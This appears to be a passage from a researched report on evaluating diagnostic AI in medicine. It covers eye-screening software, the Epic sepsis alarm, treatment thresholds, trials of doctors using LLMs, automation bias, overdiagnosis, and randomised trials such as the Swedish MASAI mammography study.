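Another 40 people had no complete expert grading. The researchers calculated that if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7% and specificity 89.8%. The study would still have passed its statistical test, but it would have missed the sensitivity target.

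An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. The researchers attribute the ten-point drop in the clinics partly to the usual faults of case sets and partly to a tougher reference standard. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same flat pictures that the software read. In the clinics, they graded wider, stereoscopic pictures taken by professionals, so they could find disease that was not visible in the software's pictures.

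OCT scans showed swelling at the center of the retina in 19 people, but the expert readers had identified it from the photographs in only 6 of them. When the researchers added the scans to the reference standard, the tool's sensitivity fell to 85.9%.

The study did not test any doctors, but Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough, but IDx-DR would have to catch far fewer cases than it did in this study to fall below most of that range.

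### Eye-screening tools since 2018

The FDA cleared a second autonomous reader, EyeArt, in 2020. Its maker reports 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity, according to *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have installed IDx-DR.

Later tests show that such percentages depend heavily on the grading scale. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a study of IDx-DR on images from a Dutch diabetes service. Three retinal specialists graded the patients on two established scales. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% on one scale and 68% on the other, while its specificity was nearly the same on both. A required sensitivity of 85% therefore means little unless the regulator or buyer also names the scale.

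In the independent American comparison of seven retinal tools, all the results were lower than those the companies had reported from in-house tests. The companies had insisted on anonymity, so a clinic could learn that one product missed about half the people who needed a specialist, but not which product it was. Cleland and colleagues argue that only companies willing to be named should be allowed to take part in such studies. A British team has since compared products by name for England's diabetic eye-screening program.

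Buyers of other eye tools often have less evidence to rely on. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 36 products on sale and found no peer-reviewed evidence for seven of them. Only 38% of the 131 studies it found were independent of the manufacturer, and only 27% reported the software version. Without the version, a hospital cannot tell whether it is buying the product that researchers tested.

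A reporting standard now covers this last defect. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist for accuracy studies. Researchers who follow it report the tool's version number, whether they chose the cut-off beforehand, how they handled unreadable results, and whether the share of ill people in the study matches the share among patients the tool would be used on. The standard doesn't set a minimum quality for studies, so a poor study can satisfy it by describing its faults fully.

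### The Epic sepsis model

IDx-DR went on sale after its accuracy study, but hundreds of hospitals were using the best-known sepsis alarm in the US before outside researchers had tested it adequately. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released the alarm in 2018. The alarm computes a risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes.

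Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh and colleagues got 0.63 when they checked the model in 2021 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model set off an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to assess eight patients to find one true case. The model still missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis.

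Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted, because a warning is useless by then. Singh's criticism was that Epic's definition doesn't matter clinically, not that its analysis was wrong. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that the model's use of antibiotics as an input probably contributed too. When a score rises because a doctor has started treatment, it partly reflects what the doctor already suspected.

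Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and it beat the first version at every site. This time the outside figures were close to Epic's own. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned second version silently at three hospitals near Boston and found a similar result per patient. The figures in the table's last column depend on the cut-off, which differed between studies.

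| Source of the figures | Version | AUC per patient or stay | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 1 | 0.76–0.83 | |
| University of Michigan | 1 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Epic | 2 | 0.83–0.86 | |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The second version is clearly better at ranking patients, but nurses and doctors deal with alerts one at a time. Wong and colleagues calculated that, at a cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis patients, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. That cut-off ranged from 14 out of 100 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could get far more alerts than it expected or miss far more patients.

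The 60% figure also excludes some of the hardest patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

Tuttle and colleagues showed that the scoring method can change how accurate a sepsis model appears. The usual method uses the highest score from the hours just before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score from the whole stay for patients without it, so it leaves out false alarms from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. When the team instead tested every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Muting the alarm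 for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. Wong and colleagues, who used versions tuned to each site and assessed each score separately, found higher AUCs, between 0.75 and 0.85, for sepsis in the next 12 hours.

In the four-site study, unlike the silent one, doctors could see the alerts. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if somebody had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help create the case it predicted. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large distortion unlikely. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alarm for patient care. A hospital may be unwilling to hide a tool's output once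 it is in use, which is a practical reason to test the tool before switching it on.

Although the second version has better evidence behind it, more than 100 organizations were still using the first in August 2025, according to Epic. By then, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

### Being right and being useful

A tool can correctly flag a patient without helping them. In the 2021 test, Epic's first version correctly flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but 660 of them were already getting prompt treatment. The other 183, or 7% of all the sepsis patients, had not received antibiotics promptly. An alarm might have sped up their treatment, but the study could not show whether it would have.

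The second version looks more promising in this respect. When it caught a case, its typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the site. Staff may not use those hours well, however, because most of the alerts they see are false. Wong and colleagues say they did not design their study to measure deaths, and a silent trial cannot measure a tool's effect on deaths or staff time. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent run in a laboratory can suggest but not establish that a tool would reduce pathologists' work.

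The IDx-DR study likewise assessed only the diagnosis, not how many flagged patients went on to see a specialist or whether any of them kept sight they would otherwise have lost. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result. The tool was not designed to detect glaucoma, but a patient told that the eye test was clear may skip an examination that would have found it. However, fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye examinations, so for many the alternative to IDx-DR is no examination.

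## How a correct diagnosis does or does not help the patient

A correct diagnosis improves a patient's health only if people act on it and the action works. Long before AI, doctors sometimes failed to act on the results of scans and swabs. Treatment can also leave a patient worse off if the doctor acts on too little evidence or treats a disease that would never have caused trouble.

### From a result to better health

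*Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) divides the process from test to treatment into five steps: a clinician gives the test, considers the result, combines it with other evidence to reach a diagnosis, chooses a treatment and carries it out. For AI, it helps to divide the process a little further, because a hospital can install software that its staff then ignore.

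| Link in the chain | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The software produces a result | No photograph of the eye is clear enough |
| A clinician sees the result | The hospital has muted the alarm |
| The clinician believes it | The doctor puts more trust in an older test |
| The diagnosis changes | The doctor had already recognised the disease |
| The treatment changes | The surgeon operates whatever the scan shows |
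| The patient follows the plan | The patient misses the appointment |
| The treatment works | No drug slows the disease |

Losses compound across the links. If there are seven links and each holds for 90% of the people whom a tool correctly flags, only 48% of them benefit. In practice the rates usually differ from link to link, but a large gain in accuracy can easily shrink to a small gain in health. Trials of tests therefore often need far more patients than trials of treatments. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012) complain in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* that researchers rarely run such trials, and the number of patients needed may be one reason.

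Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues collected examples from trials that assigned patients to different tests and followed them through treatment. In one, PET scans correctly identified lung cancer patients whose disease had spread too far for surgery to help. The scans did not reduce the number of these patients who had their chests opened, because surgeons still wanted to confirm the finding by operating. In another trial, a genetic test on nasal swabs was meant to distinguish viral from bacterial lung infections sooner, but treatment started no earlier because doctors still waited for the slower bacterial results.

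Other tests did improve patients' health. Patients who caught pneumonia on a ventilator had fewer days of fever and came off the machine sooner when doctors used a rapid test to learn which antibiotics would work. The rapid test gave results an average of 2.8 days earlier than the standard test. Doctors also found more early bladder cancers with fluorescent light than with white light alone. Surgeons treated these cancers at once, and fewer came back.

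A new test can be useful without being more accurate. Breast surgeons who sample one or a few lymph nodes instead of removing the whole group cause much less swelling and numbness in the arm. Patients with chest pain reported better health after going to a specialist unit than after going to an emergency department, although the two groups had equivalent treatment and heart problems. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues suggest that a thorough investigation may have reassured the patients who went to the specialist unit. An AI tool that is only as accurate as a doctor could also help by giving an answer the same afternoon.

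They recommend that trials record what happens at each link as well as the final outcome. Without such records from the lung cancer trial, readers might have blamed the scanner for a failure that the researchers could trace to the surgeons' preference for operating.

### The treatment threshold

Even when staff act on every result, they may do more harm than good. How sure a doctor should be before treating depends on how much the treatment helps people who have the disease and how much it hurts people who don't. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer turned this into a formula in 1975.

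Call the probability of disease p. Let B be the benefit of treating a person who has the disease, and H the harm of treating a person who does not, both in the same unit, such as weeks of healthy life. Treating a patient gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H, so it is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + B) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), which shows that it depends only on the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H). If a treatment helps the sick nine times as much as it harms the healthy, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%.

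In the earlier clinic example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity flagged 18 ill patients and 98 healthy ones, so a flagged patient had a 15.5% chance of being ill. The table compares treating every flagged patient to treating nobody.

| | B = 9, H = 1 | B = 8, H = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment threshold | 10% | 20% |
| Gain from treating 18 ill patients | 162 | 144 |
| Harm from treating 98 healthy patients | 98 | 196 |
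| Net effect | +64 | −52 |

The tool is equally accurate in both columns, but treating the people it flags helps in the first and harms in the second. To break even in the second column, the clinic could have no more than 72 false positives, which would require a specificity of about 93%. An accuracy study alone can't show whether a specificity of 90% is good enough, because B and H come from studies of the treatment.

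The formula can also be used to identify tests that are not worth doing because no result would change the treatment. A patient in this clinic starts with a 2% chance of disease, and a positive result raises it past 10% but not past 20%, so the test could change the decision of a doctor whose threshold is 10% but not of one whose threshold is 20%. National Academies Press gives the example of an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. A doctor whose threshold is 50% would treat the patient either way.

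Doctors can also order another test before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) therefore has two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat above the upper one. Suppose that a second test in the clinic finds all 18 ill patients, wrongly confirms 10 of the 98 healthy ones, and does each person half a unit of harm through discomfort and risk. With B at 8 and H at 2, treating the 28 confirmed patients gains 144 units and loses 20, and the harm from testing subtracts another 58. The result is a net gain of 66 units, compared with a net loss of 52 if the clinic treated everyone without the second test. Eye screening works this way, since a positive result sends the patient to a specialist rather than straight to treatment. It therefore makes sense to judge the software together with the examination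 that follows it.

Doctors seldom use the formula. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, its thresholds often look implausibly different from the ones doctors apply in practice. One reason may be that the original version ignored how much a particular patient minds each outcome. In the first column of the table, a patient who minds the harm of treatment twice as much as the calculation assumed has a threshold of 2/11, or 18%, so a positive result is no longer enough to justify treatment.

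They also derive a different threshold for tools that forecast an event, such as a second blood clot in someone who has already had one. The ordinary formula would count the clot twice, as both the disease and the damage it does. For these tools, the doctor should treat if the patient's risk without treatment is greater than the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. If a drug prevented 80% of clots and caused an equally serious bleed in 2% of patients, the threshold would be 2.5%.

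### What doctors do with a correct answer

The formula assumes that the doctor takes the test result at face value. Several experiments with LLMs have tested whether doctors do. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 American doctors in late 2023 and randomly assigned them to two groups. One half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus along with their usual reference works, and the other half could use only the reference works. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases, all based on real patients and never published. For each case, they wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the cases directly, using a prompt they had refined in advance.

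Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases about a year later in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 given special instructions for working with a clinician. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, pasted the answers into the system along with the case, and could then revise them. For both groups, the software could set the doctor's and the AI's opinions side by side and comment on each diagnosis.

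*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists in France, on up to ten difficult kidney cases. Clinicians in the AI group gave their own answers, read a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then change their answers.

| Trial | Model | Score | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
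|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | Points for reasoning (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Customised GPT-4 | Points for reasoning (mean) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | Customised GPT-4 | Points for reasoning (mean) | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | Correct diagnosis among the top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

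The two-point difference in the first row was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a four-point loss to an eight-point gain. GPT-4's 92% is a score based on points, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. Of the 19 points available per case, 12 were for listing findings for and against the three diagnoses, which an LLM does without tiring but a doctor with ten minutes per case may cut short. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of being right, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

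Everett and colleagues credit their trial's better results to how the software worked with the doctors. That is plausible, but other things had changed too. Fewer of their doctors were new to LLMs, and a member of the research team showed everyone how to paste in the entire case. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later consulted the AI, so some of their improvement may come from taking a second look. The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did not have that advantage and still scored higher.

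Whether the doctor or the AI went first made no significant difference to the total score, though the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who went first, possibly because the software tended to repeat what the doctor had already written, despite instructions to set the doctor's answers aside. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. A second opinion that copies the first can't catch its mistakes, and a hospital that tested the model only by itself could miss this problem.

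In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the clinician had at first been wrong. The clinicians corrected 85 of these and left the other 93 wrong. Goh and colleagues had suggested that the doctors in their own trial might have written poor prompts, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that they never tested this. Poor prompting can't explain the kidney result, because the clinicians wrote no prompts. The correct diagnosis was on the screen, and many of them didn't accept it.

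Radiologists have also been reluctant to rely on AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which the software read chest X-rays more accurately than most of them, but using it did not improve their accuracy on average. The research team concluded that the radiologists gave its output too little weight. The software helped most when the radiologist was unsure and its prediction had high confidence, and it made their readings worse when its prediction had low confidence.

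### Doctors who accept wrong answers

Persuading doctors to trust the software more carries a risk, because the software is sometimes wrong. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers planted serious errors in the advice that some doctors received from GPT-4o. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice. Those who got the flawed advice still scored significantly lower than the others, according to NEJM Clinician. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 skin-disease questions without being warned that some of the model's answers were wrong. Their accuracy improved overall, but they also relied on some of the wrong answers.

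Bentegeac and colleagues reported a more reassuring result, with only one of 69 correct answers becoming wrong after a clinician saw a wrong suggestion. But judging by the trial's other figures, 69 is roughly the total number of initially correct answers in the AI group, including those GPT-5 agreed with, so the risk when the advice is wrong is probably higher than one in 69. In Everett's trial, doctors who consulted the AI second improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

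Doctors need a way to tell good advice from bad. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one in a trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the six cases came with seriously wrong advice. Some doctors also saw how accurate the model usually was and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on the ratings of three other LLMs. They scored significantly higher than doctors who saw the advice alone. The method depends on the other models making different mistakes, so it would be less useful for cases that all the models get wrong.

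Some writers would rather leave the doctor out. epocrates describes an article by four writers who expect AI to work alone in some kinds of care by 2030 and argue that it may soon do better without doctors at five basic thinking tasks. Two of the four have commercial interests in autonomous care. The scores in the table lend the idea some support, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that clinicians with an LLM did not always beat the LLM alone. But in the doctor trials, a clinician had already examined the patient and written a clear summary, so Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as a case for unsupervised diagnosis.

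In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors conducted consultations themselves, with or without software that suggested diagnoses. This setup is closer to ordinary practice, although the patients were still simulated. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis in 75% of consultations with the software and 65% without it.

### Members of the public

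People who consult an LLM at home have to decide what to tell it and which of its suggestions to believe. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 British adults. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They then named the conditions they were worried about and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

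The researchers assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old.

When the models were given the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. When participants talked to the models instead, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, and in fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used the models.

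The first loss occurred partly because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message lacked important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Doctors learn to ask for what patients don't know to mention. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

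The second loss came after the model had suggested something useful. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, barely better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. Even a model that asked excellent questions could fail at this stage if it didn't make the dangerous possibility stand out from the harmless ones.

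What patients do matters more for their health than knowing which disease they have. A patient who correctly suspects meningitis but waits until morning to seek care gains little from the diagnosis. The models alone chose the correct action in 56.3% of cases, while participants using a model did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants in all groups tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was.

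Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with LLMs acting as patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than people did. This is a reason to be wary of tests with simulated patients, including the one for MIRA, although MIRA's patient only had to answer questions, not interpret medical advice.

The participants were not ill, and a person with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it less well. Newer models would probably give better answers when tested alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would also do better or whether the gap between the model's score and the users' scores would just widen. They recommend testing with real users before such models go into use.

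### When a correct diagnosis does harm

Some diseases would never have troubled the patient. A man of 85 may have a prostate tumour that grows so slowly that he would die of something else without noticing it. Finding such a disease is called overdiagnosis. It differs from a false positive because the disease is present, and a pathologist examining the tissue would confirm it. In South Korea, widespread ultrasound screening multiplied the number of thyroid cancer diagnoses while deaths from the disease stayed about the same. Most of those patients had surgery, and many then needed hormone tablets for life.

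Accuracy studies cannot detect overdiagnosis, because the reference standard counts harmless disease as disease. Finding more harmless disease therefore raises a tool's sensitivity. Suppose that 6 of the 18 ill patients in the clinic had disease that would never have caused trouble. Treating them would bring no benefit and would do each of them one unit of harm, the same as treating a healthy person. With B at 9 for the other 12, the total gain would fall from 64 units to 4. If there were 7 such patients, treatment would do more harm than good, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity would be the same.

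Researchers could easily overestimate the benefit of treatment when software searches for early disease in people who feel well. Estimates of that benefit usually come from studies of patients who went to a doctor with symptoms, and they will tend to be too high for the smallest abnormalities a program can find.

Doctors can't spot overdiagnosis from their own experience. A patient who has had a harmless tumour removed does well and is grateful, just like a patient whose dangerous tumour was removed in time. Survival rates can also mislead. If 5 of 10 people with a dangerous cancer die, survival is 50%. If screening finds another 10 people whose cancers are harmless, survival rises to 75%, but the same 5 people still die. To learn whether the extra early diagnoses prevented later disease or only added to the number of diagnoses, researchers have to compare similar groups with and without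 screening and follow them for years.

A finding can also lead to further tests. A program that checks chest scans for lung cancer may mark a small spot, which leads to another scan and then a biopsy, which occasionally causes a collapsed lung. Each decision may be reasonable on its own. Healthy people also often get abnormal results if they have enough tests. If each of 20 independent blood tests is abnormal in 5% of healthy people, a healthy person who has all 20 has a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result.

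LLMs could make such chains more common, since they can suggest possibilities and tests at almost no cost. MIRA ordered more blood tests than the doctors it was compared with. Everett's system offered five diagnoses and seven next steps where the exercise asked for three of each, because its designers wanted to broaden the doctors' thinking. Extra suggestions may catch a rare disease in a puzzling patient, but when a patient has an ordinary cough, the doctor has to rule out each one. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues note that doctors already order extra tests to reassure patients or protect themselves against malpractice claims. Doctors may also find it hard to ignore a dangerous disease that software has suggested in writing.

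Sometimes diagnostic information alone harms the patient. In a randomised trial of people with lower back pain, those who had an X-ray later reported more pain and poorer health than those who had only an ordinary consultation. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues suggest that the X-rays revealed harmless irregularities, which gave patients a reason for their pain and encouraged them to behave as if they were ill. Software that reported every such irregularity would be more thorough than a radiologist who omitted some, but it might well leave these patients in more pain.

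## What randomised trials of diagnostic AI have found

A randomised trial can test the whole chain of steps from a tool's output to the patient's health. Dozens of trials of medical AI have reported results, and most favour the AI. But researchers have usually measured how much disease doctors found, not whether people recovered or died. The trials that did follow patients' health have had mixed results.

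### What researchers have chosen to measure

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023. In 65 of them, the AI significantly improved the main measure the researchers had chosen. Another five showed non-inferiority, meaning that care with the AI was not worse than the alternative by more than a margin fixed in advance. Counting both kinds, 81% of the trials favoured the AI.

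| Main measure | Trials | Significant improvement | Non-inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance | 46 | 34 | 1 |
| Care management | 18 | 15 | 2 |
| Patients' behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| Clinicians' decisions | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Diagnostic yield is the amount of disease that doctors find. Care management includes software that sets insulin doses, so some of these trials tested treatment tools.

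The 81% probably overstates how often such tools help. Han and colleagues think publication bias is likely, meaning that trials with disappointing results tend not to get published. The typical trial was small, with a median of 359 patients, and 63% took place at a single centre. Digestive medicine accounted for 37 of the 86 trials, and four research groups ran 24 of those 37. Only three trials tested systems that worked on free text, so the review has little bearing on LLMs.

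The tools did not reliably save time. Of the 52 trials that reported how long work took, 18 found that it went significantly faster with AI and 13 found that it went slower. All five radiology trials that measured time found that AI saved time, while 12 of the 32 in digestive medicine found that procedures took longer.

Later reviews haven't settled the matter. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, published in October 2026, included 54 randomised trials, but it also mixes diagnosis with other work, such as an app that adapted its messages to encourage people with diabetes and depression to walk more. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) still describes the effects on clinical decisions and patient outcomes as uncertain. Totals like these combine very different tools and measures, so the larger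 individual trials are more informative.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms. Two radiologists normally read each set of images, but breast radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could reduce radiologists' reading workload without causing more cancers to be missed. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

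The software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader, which accounts for the drop in workload. Reading nine in ten examinations once instead of twice would cut the number of readings by 45%, and the researchers measured a fall of 44%.

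| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The increase in cancers found at screening was statistically significant. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller rise, from 5.1 to 6.1 per 1,000, which narrowly missed significance. Because finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening is better, the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are missed at screening and found before the next round or within two years. They tend to be aggressive, and a programme that misses fewer dangerous tumours should have fewer of them.

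Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported this result as non-inferior in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). They had decided to count the AI as non-inferior if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the standard one. The ratio of the AI rate to the standard rate was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below 1.20, so the AI narrowly met this criterion.

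That doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The true effect could plausibly be anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. The count is correct, but if AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about four out of ten such trials. The same caution applies to the breakdown by type, in which the AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers and the other group had 89.

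Non-inferiority may be sufficient for a screening service that cannot hire enough radiologists, since the service would provide similar protection with little more than half the reading. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says many Swedish regions have already started using AI this way.

The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which is about 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without it. So the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by far more. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble, and a two-year follow-up cannot show which.

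*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, argues that the extra cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began. But a small tumour that hasn't spread might never do so. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

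The same review describes a small British experiment in which ten breast-screening readers each judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, apparently because the absence of a mark reassured them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test, so such misses would be much rarer in practice. In the Swedish trial, they would have shown up as extra interval cancers, and the trial's result rules out a large increase.

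Other breast-screening trials have used AI differently. The ScreenTrustCAD trial replaced one of the two radiologists with software and found about the same number of cancers. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools these studies with MASAI but advises against using the combined figure, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

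### Colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, software can mark suspected growths on the video while the doctor is looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two of the trials. In one, with 685 patients, the share in whom doctors found at least one adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the other, with 1,058 patients, it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Han and colleagues counted 28 trials in digestive medicine with a significant improvement in the main measure, so it is fairly certain that the software helps doctors find more adenomas.

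Experts disagree about whether patients benefit. In the first of those trials, the extra adenomas were mostly less than a centimetre across, and few growths of that size turn into cancer. Doctors generally remove what they find, and the patient may then need more frequent examinations. Neither trial measured how many people later developed or died of bowel cancer. In 2025 a guideline panel writing in the *BMJ* weakly recommended against using the software routinely, while the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way. Some indirect evidence favours the software, because doctors who find more adenomas generally have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. However, those doctors may also differ from their colleagues in other ways that affect the result.

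Using AI may also make doctors worse at finding adenomas when the software is off. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their hospitals introduced the software, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers suspect that the doctors had become used to the prompts and looked less carefully without them.

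This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so the patients may have changed as well as the doctors. For example, once a hospital has the software, the patients examined without it may not be typical. The drop was also measured over only three months. But it was about six percentage points among experienced doctors, which is large enough to matter to any hospital that uses the software in only some rooms.

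### A trial that counted deaths

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reports a hospital trial in Taiwan that measured deaths directly. The trial included 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Software estimated each patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In the intervention group, it warned the doctor when the risk was high.

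Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and the interval only just excludes it, so a second trial could easily find a smaller difference or none. The benefit appeared mainly among patients whose electrocardiograms the software rated high-risk, and those patients received more intensive care when their doctors got the warning.

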